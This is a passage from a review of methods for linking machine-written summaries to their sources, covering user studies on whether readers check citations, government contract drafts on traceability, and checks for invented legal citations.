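The researchers also tested whether the passages had influenced the output. They removed the linked passage, ran the model again and measured how much the log probability of the phrase fell. On the first collection it fell by an average of 6.17, close to the 6.41 for the most influential passage found by exhaustive search. Removing a random passage lowered it by only 0.81. In natural logarithms, a fall of 6.17 makes the phrase about 480 times less probable. Such evidence could distinguish citations the model relied on from post-rationalized ones.

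But the links worked just as well when they came from a different model. With attention from Llama 2 and text from Qwen2, the average fall was 6.18. An open model can therefore add links to the output of a commercial model whose attention nobody outside the company can see. The result also suggests that the method mostly detects how the two texts correspond, which any competent model can do, and reveals less about how a particular model wrote its sentence.

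The phrases in both collections were mostly copied word for word from the source. Attention may be less reliable for a paraphrase, and much less reliable for a sentence like "Most speakers opposed the plan". Ding and colleagues also used a version of their method without the grammar step to replace Qwen2's own citations in answers to questions. The share of fully supported sentences rose from 31% to 39% on one dataset and from 57% to 66% on another, but slightly more of the citations were irrelevant.

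### More faithful, or only easier to check

Linking a summary to its source after it is written can only help someone find and correct errors, because it doesn't change the text. Methods that cite before or during writing could make the summary itself more faithful, since a model that has to produce evidence might be less likely to write what it can't support.

The results for sui-1 show little sign of this. The trained model passed the check for unsupported content in 90.5% of its summaries, the same rate as the model it was built from. But the original model often wrote vague filler, which contains few facts to get wrong. The trained model covered far more of the main points without making more errors, so its individual claims may well have been more accurate.

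Chu and colleagues compared approaches more directly by training versions of their system that tracked the source sentences before writing the summary, wrote the summary and citations together, or looked for the source sentences afterwards. Claim precision here is the share of a summary's claims that the reference summary supports, and claim recall is the share of the reference's claims that the summary includes. Citation precision is the share of citations that match the reference and support the summary.

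| Order | Claim precision | Claim recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track, then summarize | 67.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| Both together | 64.1% | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| Summarize, then track | 58.1% | 81.2% | 66.4% |

Tracking first raised claim precision by 9 points over tracking last and lowered recall by just over 1 point. This is the best indication that selecting evidence early improves the text as well as the links. But claim precision doesn't quite measure faithfulness. If the topic is dosage and a summary adds a true fact about side effects, its precision falls because the reference doesn't contain that fact. The gain may therefore come more from summaries staying on topic than from their being more accurate. Tracking first also beat writing the text and links together by only 3 points, on 100 short abstracts, and the automatic scores agreed only moderately with a human annotator.

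Wang and colleagues found that citation quality can improve substantially with little change in the correctness of the answers. Choosing the best chunk size for citations improved their quality by 18% to 59%, depending on the model, while answer correctness changed by −2.3% to +4.4%. A model can apparently give the right answer and still cite the wrong sentence. A system with accurate citations therefore doesn't necessarily produce summaries with fewer errors.

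### What is lost in brevity and synthesis

Tying each sentence to a few passages restricts what a summary can do. In tests by Slobodkin and colleagues, summaries written one sentence at a time overlapped less with human-written summaries than the same model's ordinary summaries did (16.7 against 19.0 on a standard measure). The shortcut version, which planned and wrote in one run, scored 19.5 but had weaker support. When the model could see its earlier sentences as it wrote, about 30% of 113 sentences connected better with the rest of the text than when it could not, mostly through better use of words like "it" and "they".

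B and colleagues found that paraphrased extracts overlapped with human summaries only slightly less than direct summaries did. The scores for news were 10.4 for the extracts and 11.5 for direct summaries, and the gaps for the other sources were similarly small. News suits extraction because reporters often put the main point in one sentence, whereas the main point of a hearing may be spread over fifty speeches without being stated in any of them.

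Suppose 40 people speak at a hearing and 27 oppose the plan. "Most of the 40 speakers opposed the plan" is a short, useful and faithful summary. To support it, a citation has to include at least 21 opposing speeches and something that establishes the total. If each speech is 100 words long, a reader would need over eight minutes to check that one sentence. An extraction program with room for five sentences would probably pick a few typical objections, and rewriting them could not recover the count. A system that selects passages before writing would have to put all 21 speeches into one group.

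Worledge and colleagues found that rewriting makes answers more useful but harder to verify, and they recommend different degrees of rewriting for different settings. The degree can also vary within a document. A summary of the hearing could stay close to the transcript when reporting what each person said, then link the sentence about "most speakers" to a table with a row for each speaker's position and a passage from their speech. A reader could count the rows in under a minute and open only the doubtful ones. The table would take more work to produce than the rest of the summary, and any mistake in classifying the speakers would carry over into the count.

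## Whether readers check better when sources are shown

A table that links each speaker at a hearing to a speech saves time only if someone opens the links. Showing sources may help readers check faster, help them catch more errors, and make them trust the text more whether or not they check it. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, links could halve the time a check takes and still leave more errors in a file, if most readers see the links and decide that checking is unnecessary.

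Most experiments on these effects have used answers to questions rather than summaries.

### Finding errors in a linked summary

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links from GPT-4's summaries of doctors' notes to the notes themselves. When a reader hovered over a phrase in a linked summary, the matching passage of the note lit up beside it. Twenty people each answered four questions about summaries with real GPT-4 errors and four about summaries that doctors had verified. They had links for half of each set. Every question had five options, and participants had to tick all the correct ones.

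Participants correctly answered 28 of 40 questions about the faulty summaries with links (70%) and 5 of 40 without them (12.5%). Links also cut the average time on these questions from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. On the verified summaries, participants scored 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Access to the source clearly wasn't enough, since readers without links scored low even though a typical note had only about 300 words, little more than a minute's reading. The links probably helped by putting a wrong phrase next to the passage that contradicted it. In one summary, the doctor had ordered blood pressure tests, but according to the linked passage, the condition was stable and the current treatment continued. This supports the proposal by Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues to link incorrect sentences to the source too.

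Participants were about equally confident with and without links, so those without them had little sense of how badly they were doing.

A large limit of the test is that its questions directed people to the part of the summary that was wrong, a hint ordinary readers don't get. When participants read their own medical notes freely at the end, only three of them worked through every link. Doctors reviewed 159 of the links and judged 129 completely correct and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate how well the note supports a claim.

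When a summary covers many documents, the reader also has to work out which ones matter. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the links the same and changed only the layout, comparing a plain list of documents with two kinds of map. One map put the documents with the strongest evidence closest to the summary, in the order of the sentences they related to. The other grouped documents by topic, so that a cluster far from any summary sentence could reveal an omission. Both maps improved overall accuracy and reduced workload, with the clearest gains on tasks about which documents were relevant.

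### A passage or an explanation

Instead of a passage from the source, some tools show a model's explanation of why a statement is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They showed 162 people details that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the wording of the detail, and a third read a language model's explanation.

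The last two rows of this table are estimates from the published averages.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the extracted answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
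| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

To get the estimates, let a be the share of right answers that people accept and d the share of wrong answers that they catch. With 30% of answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(2d − 1). For the passages, the difference is 0.831 − 0.647 = 0.184, so d is about 0.81.

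The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People who read explanations approved nearly everything and missed more than half of the errors. People who read passages caught about as many errors as those who read the full article and took 28% less time. They also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the three passages sometimes lacked part of the supporting evidence. For an official record, rejecting a correct sentence is usually less harmful than approving a wrong one, since someone can check the rejected sentence again.

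The explanations were unusually one-sided. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer. Irons and colleagues point out that a model might do less harm if it gave arguments for and against an answer.

The advantage of passages may also be smaller for the kind of sentence that summaries contain. On single facts, such as a location, the type of support made no clear difference to accuracy. On lists and short syntheses, such as an article's main finding, people given the full article did better than those given explanations. They also scored higher than those given passages, but that difference was not statistically significant.

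Highlights can mislead in a similar way. For *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts in a question and use the same colours for those facts in the answer. They then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions were correct, allowing at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

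| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on incorrect answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights checked answers about 15 seconds faster but caught far fewer of the errors. A single accuracy score could hide this drop in errors caught. Suppose 10 out of 100 answers are wrong. At these rates, students with highlights would judge about 82 answers correctly, compared with 78 for students without them, but would miss 4.5 of the ten errors instead of 2.8. Highlights raise the overall score whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong, because they help people accept the many correct ones.

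Highlights hid errors here but exposed them in the medical summaries, likely in part because of where the errors were. A highlight shows that an answer uses a fact from the question, but the mistake may be in the reasoning that follows. Similarly, links to real speeches wouldn't reveal that a summary had miscounted the opponents of a plan. The medical questions also led people to compare the two texts, whereas the students could treat the colours as a sign that the answer was well founded.

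### How often readers look

People in these experiments had a reason to use the support, and Irons and colleagues excluded data from those who rarely opened it. Other studies measured whether people look at such support at all.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how often people check sources. In the first, 16 people thought aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. When an answer came with sources, participants checked them in 63.8% of cases. In the second, an online experiment with 308 people, the rate was 25.8%.

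In the think-aloud study, a researcher was present on a video call, which may have encouraged checking. ChatGPT also often left out sources until participants asked for them, and someone who asks for a source is more likely to open it. The online rate is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary reading. It averages very different habits, since 189 of the 308 people never clicked and 45 clicked every time they could.

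Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found lower rates in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, which asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems available in 2025. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened sources about as often for wrong answers (154 of 616) as for right ones (164 of 616). This is what one would expect if wrong answers read just like right ones.

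When the answer they were shown was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference in accuracy may reflect the kind of person who does. The sources were whole web pages, so finding the relevant sentence took work, and the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

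### Trust with and without checking

If most people don't open sources, showing them might simply make a text look reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people who asked a chatbot their own questions. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or chosen at random from those for other people's questions.

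Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, though the researchers report that even random citations raised trust compared with none. Participants hovered over a citation in only 9.77% of the answers that had any, and hovering showed just a web address, so most of the added trust came from people who had checked nothing.

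Readers who did check reported lower trust. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the address may have raised doubts. Either way, a high trust rating is poor evidence that showing sources helps readers check.

Higher trust doesn't always mean that people accept more errors. Kim and colleagues gave each online participant eight yes-or-no style questions, along with answers from an invented system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

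| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but they also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although about two thirds of the final answers were still wrong.

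Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit when the answer was wrong, unless the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 faulty explanations had contradictions, so something else about those three questions could explain part of the gap.

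A tool can also make people more suspicious without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two drafts by a language model, of about 300 words each. One draft compared four papers on Mars missions, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. The researchers could question a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, its answers had ordinary links to source passages. For the other, the PaperTrail tool split the answers into claims, matched them with evidence and listed relevant claims that the answers had left out.

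Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links, averaging 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22, but they edited the drafts about as much. The drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, on a scale where 1 means no changes. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

Time pressure probably played a part. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes for each draft, the system was slow, and over half of the participants mentioned being short of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". But no group was given more time, so the experiment can't show how much difference that would have made.

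Another possible explanation is that PaperTrail labelled claims in the chatbot's answers, not in the draft, so a participant who noticed an unsupported claim still had to work out whether it affected the draft. The amount of editing is also a rough measure. Two people can change the same number of words, one to correct errors and the other to improve the style, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the edits.

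### How many errors readers would find

A reader finds an error through a link only by opening the link and then recognizing the problem. Suppose a long summary has 100 linked sentences, 10 of them wrong. Readers open a quarter of the links at random and recognize 80% of the errors they open:

errors found = 10 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 2

Eight errors remain. The opening rate is close to the one in Kim and colleagues' online experiment, and the 80% recognition rate is close to the estimate for people who read passages in the study of animal articles. If recognition were perfect, readers would still find only 2.5 errors. If they also opened half the links, they would find four. At the original opening rate and the 37% success rate of people who clicked through to whole web pages, they would find about one.

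Trust affects how many errors readers find by changing how many links they open. If the links made the summary look so reliable that readers opened only a tenth of them, they would find 0.8 errors on average, however clear the passages were.

Readers can also vary widely around an average of two. If they opened links in the same pattern as the online participants, about 61% would open none and find nothing, while about 15% would open all and find eight. An organization with one reviewer per summary would get very uneven results.

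Readers would find more errors if they could choose well which links to open. If the 25 links they opened covered half of the wrong sentences, they would find four errors with the same effort. *U-Lens* was built for this kind of choice. In its 2026 evaluation, 18 people had a limited number of checks and had to decide which statements in a long answer to use them on before passing the text on to someone else.

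### From answers to summaries

Only the experiments on medical notes and on document layouts tested summaries. Two others tested similar tasks: in the work on animal articles, people compared statements with a document, and in PaperTrail, one of the drafts combined several papers. The remaining studies tested answers to questions.

The results on speed should carry over best to summaries, since a short passage is quick to read whether it supports an answer or a summary sentence. The harm from one-sided explanations probably carries over too, since a fluent justification can accompany either one.

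The rates at which readers opened sources are harder to apply to summaries. An answer to a yes-or-no question has one main claim and perhaps three sources, while a summary of a hearing may have 30 sentences with a link each. Readers could easily tire after checking the first few links. But a clerk who has to sign the minutes has more reason to check than a paid study participant answering a trivia question.

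Prior knowledge also matters. Someone who doubts a claim about Brazil's population can compare it with a rough idea of the answer, but few readers have any idea what a particular councillor said. Readers without such knowledge would have less to help them decide which links to open, and perhaps less reason to doubt a wrong sentence.

### Designs that the results support

The evidence is strongest for showing the relevant passage beside the summary, so readers can compare the two without opening a new page. Readers hovered more often than they clicked in Ouyang and Narechania's study, and the medical links required only hovering. The full document should still be easy to open for sentences that draw on many passages.

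A model's explanation shouldn't replace the source passage. When a tool shows both, Kim and colleagues suggest putting the sources above the explanation or making them more prominent. They also suggest marking contradictions automatically. In a summary, a tool could flag any sentence that seems to conflict with its linked passage, which would help readers who check only a few sentences choose the ones where checking is most likely to matter. These warnings would need testing, because readers might assume that unmarked sentences are accurate.

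Links can also run from the source to the summary. In the medical tool, holding down a key highlighted every passage of the note that the summary had used. Readers can then look for omissions in the unmarked text. PaperTrail listed omitted claims for the same purpose, but participants found the screen crowded, and its designers now propose a simple indicator with details on request.

A better interface won't help reviewers who have no time to use it. An organization could set aside time for checking and require reviewers to open the links for certain details, such as dates, sums of money and named speakers. It could also plant a few errors in practice summaries and count how many its reviewers catch, to measure detection directly instead of relying on how much they say they trust the tool.

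## Attribution in government and law

Readers of news digests can tolerate an occasional mistake if the digests are usually right, but official and legal documents need more than accuracy on average. The clerk who signs the minutes and the lawyer who signs the brief answer for every statement in them. Other people may contest those statements, which is hard if they can't trace them to a source. If 99 of the 100 statements in a hearing summary are correct but the other wrongly lists Councillor Reyes as opposing the repair, the summary still misrepresents Reyes's position.

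Some professions already require traceability to underlying sources. For US intelligence analysts, it is one of the standards in a directive called ICD 203. In Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, US Air Force staff ask how anyone could verify that a language model complies with these standards. A government that buys a language model can at least require traceability in the contract.

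### A contract clause on sources

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the US federal government and negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI suppliers, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Paragraph (e)(3) required suppliers to give the government a means of human oversight and traceability. Systems that reasoned, retrieved material or acted as agents had to summarize the steps between input and output. For retrieval, paragraph (e)(3)(iii) called for "complete source attribution including direct links and relevant excerpts".

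Companies objected mainly to other parts of the draft. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), companies criticized its broad scope, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence it gave the government. GSA extended the comment period and published a substantially revised draft on 17 June. The new version covers all GSA contracts, but only where a large language model processes government data.

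Pullin and colleagues list human oversight among the requirements that stayed. Under the June draft, the model must be able to summarize its reasoning from input to output and leave a record that others can audit, including when it retrieves material. Their account doesn't mention links or excerpts. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), from two other law firms, don't mention them either and concentrate on data ownership, foreign control and liability. The June draft clearly keeps the general duty of traceability, but these accounts don't establish whether it keeps the March wording on sources.

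The clause was still a draft when comments closed on 3 August. In its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA described the comment process as a way to gather feedback before further action, such as formal rulemaking.

In comments on the proposed clause, the trade group PSC (2026) welcomed several of the changes but asked for a clearer scope, narrower government ownership and a phased timetable. Another trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objected to the traceability duty itself. It argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only use or configure other companies' models and can't compel the disclosure of intermediate steps that the clause requires.

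That complaint is fair when it concerns a model's internal reasoning, but weaker when it concerns sources. The builder of a document retrieval system controls which passages go to the model, and can keep links to them without access to the model's internals. Trade secrets are not much of an obstacle either. Crowell & Moring report that the June draft exempts source code and model weights from disclosure, and a reader can compare a sentence with a transcript without seeing either one.

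### What the clause leaves open

Paragraph (e)(3)(iii) is about "data retrieval methods", so it may not cover the most common kind of summary. If an official uploads the 200-page hearing transcript and asks for a two-page summary, the system may have nothing to retrieve, because many models can take in the whole transcript at once. A supplier could reasonably argue that the paragraph doesn't apply. The June draft also exempts models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, where officials may well do much of their summarizing.

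Even where the paragraph applies, it doesn't specify how much text a link or an excerpt must cover. A link to the whole transcript is a direct link, and a supplier could offer one relevant excerpt for a 30-sentence summary.

The draft also doesn't require an excerpt to support the sentence. S1 in the committee record is relevant to "The repair will cost £4 million", so a system that displayed S1 beside that sentence would satisfy the draft's wording even though the sentence is wrong. The draft refers to materials "used in response generation", which concerns what influenced the model more than what supports the claim. A supplier can easily record which passages the model received, but the tests for post-rationalized citations show how hard it is to tell which ones it relied on.

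The March draft doesn't assign anyone to check the links. It requires suppliers to provide a means of oversight but doesn't require any official to use it. Both drafts require suppliers to evaluate outputs regularly against "verified factual sources", but they exclude "Data Outputs", their term for what a model generates under the contract. The evaluation would therefore skip the summaries that officials receive. It would also test whether outputs are factual, not whether they are faithful to the transcript.

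The contractor's own staff may not be allowed to check the model's outputs either. The June draft requires automated controls that keep contractors' personnel from viewing government data, which includes those outputs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that people working on a contract need to read the outputs to do their jobs, and asked GSA to clarify whether personnel may review them for accuracy. It also said that comprehensive fact-checking of every output is infeasible at scale.

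The same paragraph requires activity logs that don't capture government data. Such a log could record that a sentence came from page 40 of the transcript but couldn't include the excerpt itself, so the system would have to keep the excerpt with the summary.

An agency could fill most of these gaps in its own specification. It could require each summary sentence to link to a passage that entails it, tell the supplier to mark any sentence without one, and name an official to check the links before filing. Both drafts let the government test systems with its own benchmarks, which could include citation recall and precision.

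### Exact quotations from the Italian parliament

One way to settle the size of an excerpt is to put exact quotations in the summary. Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026), in *Who Speaks Matters*, did this with a public system called ParliamentRAG, which describes the positions of the ten parliamentary groups in Italy's Chamber of Deputies on any topic a user enters. It draws on 40,416 speeches from the legislature that began in October 2022. The speeches form about 151,000 passages, and the system stores the position of each one in the official transcript, down to the character. It then works in four steps:

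1. The program finds passages close in meaning to the question, as well as speeches by deputies who signed related bills.
2. It ranks the passages. Relevance counts for 35% of the score, political substance (as opposed to procedural talk) for 25%, coverage of all the groups for 20%, variety for 15% and the speaker's authority for 5%.
3. For each group, it picks the speaker with the most authority on the topic, based on committee work, earlier speeches, bills, profession and education.
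4. A language model writes a section on each group and leaves a placeholder wherever a quotation belongs. Ordinary software then fills the placeholders with text from the transcript.

ParliamentRAG's model never writes the quotations, so it can't alter them. On 15 topics, every ParliamentRAG quotation matched the transcript word for word, compared with 95% of those from Google's NotebookLM.

Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, also compared the two systems without knowing which was which. In 67 comparisons, they preferred ParliamentRAG for its coverage of sources 25% of the time and NotebookLM 5% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. For the quality of the answer, they preferred NotebookLM 45% of the time and ParliamentRAG 30% of the time. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. The systems ran on different language models,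 and NotebookLM worked from passages that ParliamentRAG's search had selected, so the test can't show how much exact quotation reduces readability.

Tritella and colleagues write that the design ensures verifiable evidence for all claims. In fact it guarantees only that the quotations are exact, because the model still writes the prose around them. Here is what could happen with the committee record:

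> Councillor Reyes backs the repair and "would support it".

The three quoted words appear in S3, so this sentence would get a perfect score for quotation faithfulness. But it omits the condition that the county pay half, and the quotation marks make it look more trustworthy than a paraphrase.

An exact quotation may also be unrepresentative of the speaker's group. ParliamentRAG conveys each group's position mainly through one speaker, so a divided group could look united. A journalist who checked the original speech would find any condition the quotation left out, but would have to read other members' speeches to discover disagreement within the group.

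### Lawyers' duty to check

Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, even if software drafted it. In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who relies on a model's output without appropriate independent verification could breach the duty of competence.

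In an example from the opinion, a lawyer who has a model summarize many long contracts would not necessarily have to read them all, provided the lawyer had first checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts by hand and found them accurate.

This saves a lot of reading, but a sample measures only average accuracy. Suppose the lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors. Even if 9.5% of the tool's summaries were faulty, a clean sample of that size would come up one time in 20:

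(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, about 28 of the next 300 summaries would have an error, and the lawyer couldn't tell from the sample which ones. With links to the source text, the lawyer could at least check the most important terms in each contract.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has stricter rules. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025, allows lawyers to summarize documents and transcripts with generative AI, but not to generate the content of affidavits or witness statements. Authors who use it to prepare written submissions must verify in the submissions that the legal citations and references to evidence exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. They can't rely on generative AI alone for this check. GSA's March draft didn't specify who must do the checking or what they must verify.

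Rules and penalties have not stopped invented citations from appearing in court filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 filings that contain them, and the number is growing each year. Some of the lawyers responsible told judges they had not had time to check their citations. The checking then falls to the opposing side, law clerks and judges, who also have little time for it.

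### Invented cases and misused ones

A citation to a real case that doesn't support the claim can be harder to catch than an invented citation. In a Nevada case, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which doesn't exist, as a search of a complete database would show. In a federal case in Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about what a defamation plaintiff must demonstrate. That case exists but contains nothing on the point, and someone has to read it to find that out.

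Specialist legal research tools search a database before they answer, which makes them less likely to invent cases, but they can still misdescribe real ones. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools of this kind and found hallucinated content more than 17% of the time, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026). That figure is out of date because the tools and the models behind them have changed.

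Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations, while the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, invented only 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

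These rates aren't comparable with the 17%, because they cover only cases that don't exist or whose name doesn't match the reference. A real case cited for the wrong point counted as correct.

To test whether AI could do the checking, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,300 short legal excerpts, most of them from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and planted faults in half of the excerpts. Five models then checked the excerpts for errors by searching legal databases and the web. The table shows how many of the planted faults GPT-5 found.

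| Fault | What a checker has to do | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up the reference | Over 80% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Compare the two | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | Read the cited page | 52.8% |
| The quotation has altered words | Compare the texts word for word | 95.2% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | Read the case and judge | 83.2% |

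The last figure may overstate the model's performance. Part of the test for that fault used 300 statements that language models had made about cases. Only 42 of them were correct, so a checker that rejected every statement would have done well on that part.

GPT-5 raised many false alarms. About six in ten of its warnings were about text that the researchers had not marked as faulty, and the share would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer faults. Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, was right in 76.1% of its warnings but found only 62.8% of the faults. Neither system is accurate enough for a lawyer to skip the reading, but either could help a lawyer decide where to start. GPT-5's checks also found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made before chatbots existed.

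No single check catches all of these faults. Exact matching, as in ParliamentRAG, would catch a quotation with one word replaced by a synonym, but not a genuine quotation attached to the wrong claim. An entailment check would tend to catch the misplaced quotation but miss the synonym.

When a model summarizes one supplied document, software can easily reject invented identifiers. The remaining fault, citing a real passage that doesn't support the sentence, is harder to detect.

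Courts also care how precise a reference is. One federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would "disregard citations to caselaw that are not supported by pinpoint citations", meaning references to the exact page. A link to a whole transcript would probably not meet that standard.

### Access to the originals

US courts had a rule for summaries of very long records well before language models existed. Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the contents of voluminous records that can't be conveniently examined in court. The party must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order the party to produce them in court.

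Attribution rests on a similar principle, that nobody should have to accept a summary without being able to compare it with its source. Rule 1006 doesn't require a reference for each statement, so an opponent may have to search thousands of pages. But an opponent has a strong reason to look for errors, unlike the participants in online experiments, most of whom never opened a source. Attribution may therefore be more useful in a lawsuit than in a chatbot.

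Rule 1006 also suits conclusions that no single passage can support. For example, a total drawn from 5,000 invoices depends on all of them, and an opponent who has the invoices can recalculate it.

Readers can't check a citation against a source they can't access. US court opinions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues point out that the official federal system charges by the page and that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. Free databases are incomplete, and 132 correct citations in their benchmark were missing from CourtListener, a large free collection. A checker without access to a real source can mistake it for an invented one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of the missing citations as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

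Page numbers are often available only from commercial publishers, which largely explains why every model did badly on wrong page numbers. These gaps most affect people without lawyers, who are more likely to rely on a chatbot and less likely to have a subscription. In Canada, where one free database covers all the courts, a tribunal could reasonably expect a litigant to look a case up. A public body that publishes summaries with links should also publish the linked documents and keep them at the same addresses.

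### Showing lawyers what a summary left out

A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before a trial, and its transcript can run to hundreds of pages. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype for lawyers who correct machine-written deposition summaries. It deals with omissions as well as unsupported claims.

A language model first extracts the key facts from the deposition transcript, each as a self-contained sentence with page and line numbers. A model then compares this list with the summary and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. It also checks whether each citation in the summary is accurate and sufficient. The lawyer sees the transcript, the summary and the results side by side and decides what to change. In another mode, the tool lines up two summaries of the same deposition and highlights facts that appear in only one or in neither.

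In one example, the summary valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The cited testimony contained the amount but didn't specify life insurance, so the tool marked the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who checked only the figure would probably have accepted the citation.

Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the tool with examples from nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines. They do not report how often the labels were right, or whether lawyers who used the tool found more errors or finished sooner. They cite an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust and cut their editing time, but neither effect shows that the experts caught more mistakes.

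The list of facts is itself a summary, so it can also leave things out. If the model omits Okafor's objection from the list, the tool can't report it as missing. If the list is very long, the lawyer still has to decide which missing facts matter. The researchers plan to let users add facts and mark some as vital, which would help with both problems. A lawyer preparing for trial usually knows some points the summary must include, and could enter them before seeing what the model wrote.

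### Should every sentence need a source?

A government or court could require a supporting passage for every sentence of a machine-written summary. The main argument for this is that the office producing the summary can attach the passages once and save the search for everyone who later relies on the summary or disputes it. If five parties to a hearing each checked a two-page summary, they would spend about 20 hours reading the transcript, or one hour reading linked passages. The person who signs the summary would also have a definite task, to check each sentence against its passage, and anyone who contests a sentence would know which passage to argue about.

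The amount of work involved is a serious objection for some documents. In the legal benchmark, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check an excerpt, which had about 3.5 citations on average. The longest brief that the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations, which would take more than 4,000 steps at that rate. But much of this work is finding cases and getting their text. A summary of a single transcript needs no such search, so requiring passages for it should take far less work.

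The more worrying objection is that links could give false assurance. A rule that every sentence must have a link would encourage suppliers to attach the closest passage whether or not it supports the sentence. The rule should therefore require that linked passages support their sentences, and let the system mark a sentence as unsupported. An agency would also have to test a sample of the links, because suppliers have little reason to report their own bad ones.

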